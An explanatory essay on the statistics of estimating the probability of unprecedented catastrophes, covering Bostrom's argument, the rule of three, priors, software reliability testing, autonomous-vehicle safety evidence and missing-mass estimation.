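# Statistical limits on learning the probability of catastrophes never yet observed

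## Why catastrophes without precedent cannot be learned by trial and error

People usually estimate a danger from past cases. A health ministry can say roughly how many people influenza will kill next winter because influenza has killed people every winter on record. But no nuclear war has ended civilisation, no disease has killed everyone, and no physics experiment has destroyed the planet. Physicists, philosophers, insurers and risk analysts have still tried to estimate the probability of such catastrophes, though they have no past occurrences to study and the first one might leave nobody alive to study it.

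The difficulty is greatest for the protector, meaning the person, institution or AI system responsible for preventing the event. In most fields, a protector can make a mistake, examine the damage and do better next time.

### How people learn the rates of ordinary harms

The usual method works well for road deaths. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). If deaths came one by one at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move a yearly total of that size by about 190 in either direction (the square root of the count). In practice it moves the total somewhat more, because some crashes kill several people. The total fell by about 2,600 from 2024 to 2025, a drop too large for chance to explain,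 so analysts can look for a cause.

Drug side effects work in much the same way. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses liver damage as an example. Doctors know what a damaged liver looks like, laboratory tests detect it, and patient records let researchers count the cases, so the only open question is how often a new drug causes it at a given dose. This counting took longer to set up, since medicine needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems it depends on.

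Trial and error becomes less reliable for large floods because there are fewer of them to learn from. A hundred years of river gauge readings will include about ten floods of the size that comes once a decade, and perhaps one of the size that comes once a century.

Counting also shows whether precautions work. A government can lower a speed limit, count road deaths over the next few years, and then decide whether to keep the new limit. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described this as humanity's normal way of learning, and added that it works only while people can still feel the harm.

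### Bostrom's argument

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, defined an existential risk as a threat whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote, "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," and gave three premises to support this claim.

One premise is that no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Humans have long experience of dangerous animals, poisonous foods, smallpox, earthquakes and wars, but even the worst of these did not settle the long-term fate of the species. Bostrom thought there was probably no significant existential risk before the first atomic test, apart from large asteroids and comets. Some people worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts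 it as an existential risk because those who ordered it had to act on what they knew, which left some probability of disaster. Probability in this sense measures the state of someone's knowledge, so it does not require a long run of tests in which some ignite the atmosphere.

The argument against learning by trial and error depends on the premise that nobody can survive such a catastrophe and study it. Lack of precedent is not enough, because the first serious accident at a new type of chemical plant has no precedent either, and engineers learn a great deal from it. Bostrom describes the reactive approach as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience, and every step needs survivors with the means to act. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the same point in 1983, when he said that theories of the world's end are "not amenable to experimental verification – or at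 least, not more than once", a line Rowe and Beard (2018) quote at the start of *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*.

The remaining premise is that laws, moral norms and security policies grew out of repeated accidents, so they have not adapted to kinds of accident that have never happened. Bostrom also suspected that people find it hard to take seriously what they have never witnessed. James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, restates the problem in the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's terms. Because mistakes are harmful, animals and people form habits that work for whole classes of problem, which lets them make fewer mistakes when they meet another problem of the same class. Humanity cannot form such a habit for existential catastrophes by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first mistake.

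This premise is weaker than the other two, since some organisations manage with little error to learn from. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts research that began partly from puzzlement over groups in which the first error was the last trial, and which in the best cases were nearly error free. But such a group is part of a larger society. If it fails, outsiders can investigate and its rivals can change their procedures. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders who could learn from its failure.

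Bostrom concluded that people must foresee new types of threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) similarly argues that frequency counts and medical trials reveal a harm only after someone has suffered it, which makes them useless when the harm is ruin. Bostrom notes in a footnote that small meteor strikes help to quantify the chance of a large one, but most of the serious existential risks have no milder version to learn from.

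### The case against trial without error

More than twenty years earlier, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had attacked the policy that Bostrom would recommend. He did so in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that there is no learning without error. First models are rarely reliable, and later users benefit from the repair of faults that harmed early users, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have been approved if it had first had to be proved harmless.

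Wildavsky wrote in the letter that when trials are forbidden, "only theory is left," and people can use theory to imagine any number of evils that have never occurred. He argued that a society that tries to guard against all of them will use up the resources it needs to recover from any it misses. He preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and to rely on resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they arise, for the rest.

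Resilience does not answer Bostrom's central premise, because it requires survivors. The complaint about endless conceivable evils is harder to dismiss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses it under the name philosophers now use, "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone who describes a large enough disaster can prohibit almost anything. Wildavsky's own advice is to cover the most likely and most dangerous cases, but nobody can do that without some idea of which cases those are, so both sides of the dispute need probabilities.

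### Survivable, terminal and unimagined events

Writers on risk use "unprecedented" for situations that differ a good deal in what anyone could ever learn about them.

People could still learn by trial and error from some catastrophes that have never occurred, because most people would survive them, but the harm would be terrible. A US terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta, a scenario that Carpenter and colleagues reprint in full. Nobody has ever set off such a bomb there. If somebody did, insurers would know far more the next day about how the material spreads and what the clean-up costs, but they would learn little from a single case about how often to expect another. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations interpret such rare events,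 and how the need to agree on an interpretation competes with the need to get it right.

Nobody survives a terminal event to learn from it. Bostrom's argument is about such events, and it is much weaker when applied to every large disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, distinguishes global catastrophes that would lead to extinction from those that would not. It is hard to tell in advance which kind a catastrophe would be. Bostrom listed all-out nuclear war as an existential risk partly because nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it.

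Burton objects to drawing the line so firmly, arguing that treating a catastrophe as an event that either happens or does not distracts from the process leading up to it, where people could intervene. The objection has some merit, since the early stages of a terminal catastrophe may well be survivable and therefore open to study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this approach to one hazard. It replaces the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones, such as the probability that overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the probability that they stop it once they have detected it. Experiments can address both. The paper concedes that the final estimate still depends on assumptions about steps that no one has observed.

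Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those still unimagined. An analyst can at least identify an imagined event whose probability is unknown, but cannot assign a probability to a specific event that nobody has imagined. An analyst who reasons only from past disasters will leave unimagined events out altogether. For this reason, Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes an entry called "Something unforeseen". Humanity might or might not survive such an event, and deciding how much probability to set aside for it is a separate statistical problem.

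### Rates, bounds, priors and tails

A protector wants to know the **catastrophe rate**, the probability that a given kind of catastrophe happens in one year, or in one trial such as a single run of an experiment. A dam with a 1% chance of failing each year has a rate of 1 in 100 per year.

When analysts calculate the risk over many years from the risk in one year, they usually assume **independence**, meaning that what happens in one year does not change the chances in another. Under that assumption, a dam with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of lasting a century. This calculation is wrong if a crack that opens this year makes failure more likely next year.

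A period without the event sets an **upper bound** on its rate. Suppose a dam has stood for a hundred years. If its chance of failing were 3% a year, it would have had slightly less than a 5% chance of lasting that long, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the annual rate is below about 3%. Such a bound is easy to misread as an estimate. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists argued that the chance of its destroying the Earth during a ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a negative result of this form does not establish the actual risk, which could be a little under the bound or zero.

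A **prior** is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible rates before looking at the data. Two inspectors might agree that a dam's chance of failing each year is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. One thinks the two figures equally likely, while the other distrusts the builder and gives 90% to the worse figure. Both then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. After twenty years without a failure, the first inspector should give the worse figure 11%, and the second should still give it 53%. After two hundred years without a failure, both would put it close to zero. The prior can decide the answer until there is enough data to outweigh it.

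The **tail** is the part of a probability distribution that covers the rarest and largest values. If a river peaks at around three metres in most years, an eight-metre flood is in the tail. People who build flood walls are concerned almost entirely with floods in the tail.

### Why the size of a tiny probability matters

Eighty years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about whether its annual probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Such a record would have a 92% chance of occurring at the higher rate and a chance of almost exactly 100% at the lower one. Yet the difference greatly affects how much prevention is worth. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the higher rate amounts to an average of eight million deaths a year, and the lower rate to an average of eight. If a government valued each life at $1 million, purely for illustration, complete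 prevention would be worth up to $8 trillion a year at the higher rate and $8 million at the lower one. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would raise both figures.

How precise a probability estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard note that weighing the costs and benefits of a particular measure, or setting an insurance premium, requires an accurate figure, while choosing which danger to tackle first requires only the right order. Groups that want to coordinate may need only a limit they can all accept. One published estimate that Rowe and Beard cite puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia somewhere from 0.001% to 7%. The upper end is 7,000 times the lower, so the range is too wide for an insurer to price. But Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is itself a reason to give the danger more attention,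 whereas policy makers tend to see a wide range and conclude that too little is known to act. Sometimes not even a range is available. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes increasingly sophisticated scenarios of AI catastrophe but few methods for assigning probabilities to them, which makes it hard to set risk thresholds or rank precautions.

### What people use in place of trial and error

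The fullest inventory of substitutes for trial and error is *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which collects 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorts the methods behind them into ten types. Some authors argue from very general facts, such as humanity's present place in its own history. Others extrapolate from the record of smaller disasters, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a large one. Engineers draw fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to make a whole system fail, and Bayesian networks extend these to components that affect one another. Climate scientists and epidemiologists adapt large models built for milder cases. The remaining methods rely on judgement, and range from one expert's opinion through surveys and structured group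 discussion to betting markets. In 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, the figure rested at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Beard and colleagues graded each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness and how easily a small research group could apply it. None did well on all four. The methods with the best overall grades were also among the hardest to carry out. General arguments, which anyone can apply, scored very low on the other three criteria, although Beard and colleagues think they may still help people choose a prior, a choice that matters more than usual when evidence is this sparse. Even two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic got answers that differed by a factor of more than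 ten million.

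## What a record with no occurrences can show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, making it the world's second nuclear-armed state. In the 77 years since, no two nuclear-armed states have fought each other with nuclear weapons. This clean record is the simplest kind of evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. It is clean partly because it counts only exchanges, in which both sides use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but those attacks do not count because Japan had no nuclear weapons.

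### The rule of three

Suppose that the chance of an exchange is the same number p in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of one clean year is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 77 years with no occurrences, it gives 3/77, or about 3.9% a year. Solving the equation exactly gives 3.8%.

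An upper limit of 3.9% a year is weak. At that rate, the world would have only about a 2% chance of getting through a century without an exchange. The limit also falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the length of the record. Lowering it to 0.39% would take 770 years without an exchange, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confidence" has two very different meanings. The 95% here is confidence in the classical sense, which measures how unlikely the record would be at higher rates. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3.9%, which nobody can calculate without a prior.

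### From a bound to an estimate

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs an estimate of the rate as well as a limit on it. The observed frequency, zero exchanges in 77 years, gives an estimate of zero, which hardly anyone believes.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century. Under his rule of succession, if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would put the odds far higher. For the nuclear record, the rule gives a chance of 1/79, or about 1.3%, a year.

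Laplace's rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the prior is uniform, meaning that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Other priors could also be said to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Using it is equivalent to adding half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event to the record, which gives 0.5/78, or about 0.6% a year.

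A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to each factor of ten, so a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. It suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude. But the factors of ten continue forever towards zero, so anyone using this prior must choose a lowest possible rate. The estimate is about 0.3% a year with a cut-off at 1 in 10,000 and about 0.08% with a cut-off at 1 in a billion.

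| Prior | Estimated rate per year | Rate that the true one is 95% likely to be below | Chance of another 77 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1.3% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 2.5% | 71% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 84% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.5% | 96% |

Every row uses the same 77 years, yet the highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest. The last two rows differ only in the lowest rate the prior allows. The record can't show which choice is better, because at rates that low, 77 years would almost certainly pass without an event. A record with zero events therefore puts an upper limit on the rate, but the prior determines the estimate below that limit. Only an extremely pessimistic prior can override the limit. Someone who began almost certain that the rate was 10% a year could still believe it, but would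 have to accept that the world had avoided catastrophe despite having only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so.

Counting years also throws information away, since it treats the year of the Cuban missile crisis like any other.

### The dispute over priors

Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, and they disagree about how to handle it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue against all "uninformative" priors, which are meant to let the data determine the estimate, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). They reuse an example about contrast agents, substances that help radiologists see organs on a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction.

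The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The uniform prior gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians also call uninformative can push it arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and his co-authors conclude that no analysis of this kind can be objective. They also point out that these symmetrical priors give even odds that more than half of all patients will react, which no doctor would believe. In the nuclear case, such a prior would have given even odds in 1949 that the annual probability of an exchange was above one half.

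They prefer a prior that records what people know. In their example, the doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. A prior fitted to those two judgements carries about as much weight as observing 28 patients. Combined with the 167 clean cases, it gives an estimated risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

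"It is better to be candid than conservative," they write. This was personal for Smith, whose newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The programme had never produced a false positive, so estimating its false-positive rate was a zero-numerator problem. Cautiously assuming the highest rate that the rule of three allows would make the danger to Casey look smaller. It would put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%, compared with about 5% using a prior based on medical advice.

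In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) defend the uniform prior as the best uninformative prior and show that few of the common alternatives agree with the rule of three. They also correct writers who took the rule to mean, with 95% confidence, that a second experiment of the same size would produce at most three events. The true confidence is between 87.5% and 93.75%, so they suggest a "rule of four" instead.

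Other statisticians accept the need for a prior but want a better default. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, studied detectors that had counted nothing, found no acceptable classical solution, and compared several priors. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, showed that the usual default priors pull the estimate towards the edge or the middle of the range, most strongly when events are few.

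Winkler and his co-authors have the stronger argument about default priors, since nobody has found one that lets a zero count alone determine the estimate. But their remedy, an informative prior, works best when there is relevant evidence to base it on. The doctors could draw on the known risk of an old contrast agent, whereas nobody has a comparable record for nuclear exchanges. An analyst could start from the frequency of wars between major powers, but would then have to guess how many would turn nuclear.

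### How long engineers would have to test

Engineers met the same problem when they began using software to control aircraft. Regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of running one copy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli instead calculated the expected time to the first failure for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It was 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

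Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One was to find and repair bugs, plot how the failure rate falls with each repair, and extend the line. But testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. They extended the lines for six real programs to the target failure rate. Finding the last bug that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, even if the line stayed straight.

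The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would think the system more than 300 times safer than it was. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

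Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. They worked out the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours, for an observer who began with no useful knowledge of its failure rate:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more. The first row of the nuclear table shows the same result, because Laplace's prior expresses nearly the same ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people could quibble over how to represent ignorance, but thought no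 quibble could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A strong enough prior can close it, but then the observer's confidence comes mostly from the prior rather than the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 must believe in the million hours almost as firmly before the test begins.

A good record for the method that produced a system gives only limited assurance about the system itself. If a company has used the same method on eight products and all eight met the target, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 10 chance that the ninth will miss it. Some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, but people learned this by using them. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

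In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited a paper they had written about twenty years earlier and found that its basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands (occasions when the system has to act), while a newer reactor design proposed for Britain called for no more than one failure in a billion. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether those tests were realistic and would detect a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed that the industry still did not collect evidence on how well its methods worked, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

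Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone could ever demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can gather about it. Engineers may be able to run thousands of realistic tests in an afternoon on a simple shutdown device that needs to act once a day, but no laboratory can test relations between nuclear-armed states this way.

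### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini said that if they rewrote their paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. Careful design and checking are meant to remove all faults, so they are evidence that a system may have none, not that it fails at a particular rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, for using such partial knowledge without making up the rest of a prior.

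An assessor might want to show that a reactor's shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The assessor first writes down only what the evidence can support, which here is a 90% probability that the system is fault-free and so has a failure rate of zero. Infinitely many priors fit this description, because it leaves open how high the failure rate might be in the other 10% of cases.

The next step is to find the probability distribution least favourable to the claim that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. This distribution puts the whole 10% probability that the claim is false just above 1 in 1,000. A rate just above the limit is the hardest to detect of those that would make the claim false, because the tests would probably expose a much higher rate.

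The assessor then runs the tests and applies Bayes' theorem. If θ is the prior probability that the system is fault-free, b is the bound and n is the number of demands without a failure, the probability that the rate is below b is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

A system that fails just over once in 1,000 demands would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 demands without failure. The result is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 96%. The same figure holds for any other small bound b if the number of clean demands is 1/b.

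The assessor was already 90% confident before the first test, and the tests raised that to 96%. The same tests would raise confidence from 50% to 73%, or from 10% to 23%, because they multiply the odds by about 2.7 in each case. An assessor who began at 50% would need to see about 3,200 clean demands to reach 96%, roughly as many as the classical method would require.

The nuclear record works the same way. Suppose someone believed in 1949, with 90% confidence, that deterrence made a nuclear exchange practically impossible. After 77 years without one, that person could be at least 95% confident that the rate is below 1% a year. That minimum falls to 68% for someone who gave the idea a 50% chance, and to 19% for someone who gave it 10%. All three could have read the same history since 1949 and still disagree widely about the risk.

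The method makes this dependence explicit, which is its main advantage over the default priors. The assessor must still justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved free of faults after long use. But Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence much like this, and the first system of its kind has no similar systems to count.

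An answer that is conservative for one question is not conservative for every other. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a claim about an upper bound differs from the worst prior for the expected failure rate. An assessor who uses the first prior to estimate the expected failure rate will get a figure that looks cautious but is too optimistic. Casey's case involved a similar mistake, in which a pessimistic figure for the test produced a reassuring figure for the child.

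### Road-testing autonomous vehicles

Self-driving cars have become the main civilian test of these ideas, because their makers must show that fatal accidents are rare before the cars have driven enough to observe any. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study, which Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, which is the result the rule of three gives.

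Zhao and colleagues then used conservative Bayesian inference. They supposed that simulation and separately checked safety systems had already made engineers 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. The required distance fell to 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, it rose to 476 million. Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads at the time, well short of either distance. No distance would support a claim that the car was *more* than a hundred times safer, since the engineers had offered no grounds for believing it.

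The car may need many more test miles if the company wants to use it in another city. Suppose it has driven 69 million clean miles in the first. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, those miles count in full and no new ones are needed. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car must drive another 19 million miles in the new city. At 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city requires more because the engineers' strong belief in the car's safety applied to the first, and the assessor is only 80% confident that it carries over.

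*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more precise account of this penalty, using the example of a car that has driven safely in one city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Summer has fewer dangerous situations, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no worse. Even so, 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replaced only about 120 in summer. More winter driving brought diminishing gains because it could not remove the 10% doubt about whether winter was a fair guide.

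The end of a clean record can be an even bigger setback. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. As long as it never fails, the assessor loses nothing by ignoring the difference. After one failure, in one of their cases, an assessor who knows which kind occurred needs about 10 trillion further clean decisions to recover the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who only counts failures. In another case, the assessor has no evidence that both kinds of failure can occur in a good system. A single failure then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of clean decisions can restore it.

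These guarantees show how little of an assessor's confidence came from the clean record itself. They cover the worst case, so they do not mean that a sensible person should lose all trust in the car after one mistake.

### Constant rates and independent trials

Even the modest bound from the rule of three depends on assuming a constant rate and independent trials. Both assumptions are doubtful for the nuclear record. There were two nuclear-armed states in 1949 and there are nine now, and weapons, warning systems and treaties have changed many times.

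The cap can change greatly if the rate has not been constant. If the danger has grown by 5% every year since 1949, most of it lies in recent years. The early years without an occurrence then provide little evidence about the current rate, and the same 77-year record caps this year's rate at about 14% instead of 3.9%. If the danger has instead shrunk by 5% every year, the cap is about 0.3%. Nothing in the record shows which is right, because a string of zeros has no trend. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate would make their testing problem even harder, since engineers would have to estimate the rate separately for each moment that mattered.

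The assumption that trials are independent can also fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how software failures tend to come in clusters. A car's software may make one mistake after another on a confusing stretch of road, and an aircraft may meet worse and worse weather. Between clusters, the system can run perfectly for a long time, so a long clean record may mean either that the system is safe or only that conditions have been easy.

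If an assessor has some doubt about independence, more testing without failure raises the confidence they can guarantee at first but eventually lowers it. A very long run without failure fits a safe system, but it also fits an unsafe one in a long period without failures, and the worst-case calculation gives increasing weight to the second explanation. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because scattered failures would be evidence that failures do not all arrive together. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in their study of self-driving cars, though the fall began later when the assessor had less doubt about independence.

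New technologies violate both assumptions. Their makers keep changing them, so last year's clean record is partly that of a different product, and more people use them in more places each year. The copies also share a design, so ten thousand cars running the same software do not provide ten thousand independent tests of it. They may all fail together in a situation that none of them has met before. If the danger from a new technology doubled every year, the rule of three would put the upper bound on next year's probability of disaster at about 95%, whether the clean record had lasted ten years or a hundred.

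## Why no method can estimate unseen events without assumptions

Estimates based on the 77 years without a nuclear exchange differed by a factor of 16, depending on the prior. No method can settle which estimate is right from the record alone, without a prior, and a short argument about two imaginary worlds shows why.

### Two worlds with the same record

A certain catastrophe is impossible in the safe world, but in the dangerous world it has a probability of 1/n² in each of n independent trials. The chance that it happens at least once in those trials is at most n × 1/n² = 1/n. The dangerous world therefore produces a clean record with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, while the safe world always produces one. For a record of 77 years, with each year as a trial, the catastrophe would have a yearly probability of about 1 in 5,900 in the dangerous world, and the record would still be clean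 98.7% of the time.

An estimator is a rule that turns a record into an estimate, so identical records must produce the same estimate. An estimate of zero leaves out all the risk in the dangerous world, and any estimate above zero has infinite relative error in the safe world, where the true probability is zero.

The argument also holds when the catastrophe is possible in both worlds. Suppose the annual rate is either 1/n² or 1/n³, where n is the length of the record in years. For a 77-year record, these rates are about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 457,000. The best compromise is about 1 in 52,000, which is wrong by a factor of nearly nine in either case. A long enough record would distinguish these two rates, but for a record of any length there are other pairs it cannot distinguish.

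For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the important measure of an estimator is its relative error, meaning the error as a share of the true value. An estimator that always gives an estimate of zero has a small absolute error, less than 0.02 percentage points in the dangerous world. That would be negligible in a forecast of late trains, but for such a catastrophe it still means a great many expected deaths. In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) use relative error because it is more informative about small quantities, and they note that statisticians already use it to judge estimates of tail probabilities.

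### The missing mass

The two worlds contain a single catastrophe that somebody has already thought of, but a protector also has to worry about kinds of event that nobody has thought of. Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen in a sample the **missing mass**. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

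Suppose an ecologist traps 1,000 moths, and 10 species appear exactly once. The **Good–Turing estimator** estimates the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the sample size. Here that gives 10/1,000, or 1%.

To see why this works, take one moth out of the sample and check whether its species appears among the other 999. If it does not, that moth would have come as a surprise. This is true of exactly 10 of the 1,000 moths. The algebra leads to the same place. A species with probability p turns up exactly once in n catches with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up over all species gives

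Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the average missing mass after n − 1 catches. The ecologist does not need to know how common any species is, as long as the catches are independent and the mix of species stays the same.

The estimator's guarantees limit only its absolute error, so they are consistent with the two-world argument. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) cites an early result that the estimator's bias, its average error over many samples, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a single sample, *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of automated discovery, gives the standard guarantee as an error of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 moths, that is roughly three percentage points. The estimate is often much closer, but a three-point margin is too wide to distinguish a danger of one in a thousand from one in a million.

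*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends the guarantee to unseen kinds that share a property chosen in advance, such as undiscovered species with a particular anomaly. In principle, the property could be that the event kills a million people. But the guarantee still bounds absolute error, so an estimator that always returns zero also satisfies it if such events are rare enough.

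Good–Turing also cannot account for terminal events, because it gets all its information from kinds seen exactly once, and nobody can record a terminal event and then go on sampling. Suppose a safety office has logged 1,000 industrial accidents, including 10 kinds that have occurred only once. The resulting estimate of 1% covers new kinds of accident that people survive. It leaves out accidents that would end civilisation, even though they are also part of the missing mass. The office can still apply the rule of three to the absence of terminal accidents, which limits their share to about 0.3%, but this limit does not depend on the 10 single sightings.

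### The impossibility theorem

Researchers already knew that Good–Turing can have a large relative error for some distributions, but not whether a better estimator could avoid the problem. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator can avoid it for every distribution. For any estimator, there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds some fixed margin, with at least some fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

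This goes further than the two-world argument, in which a longer record would eventually reveal the danger. Here the quantity being estimated, the missing mass, shrinks as the sample grows because each newly observed kind of event drops out of it.

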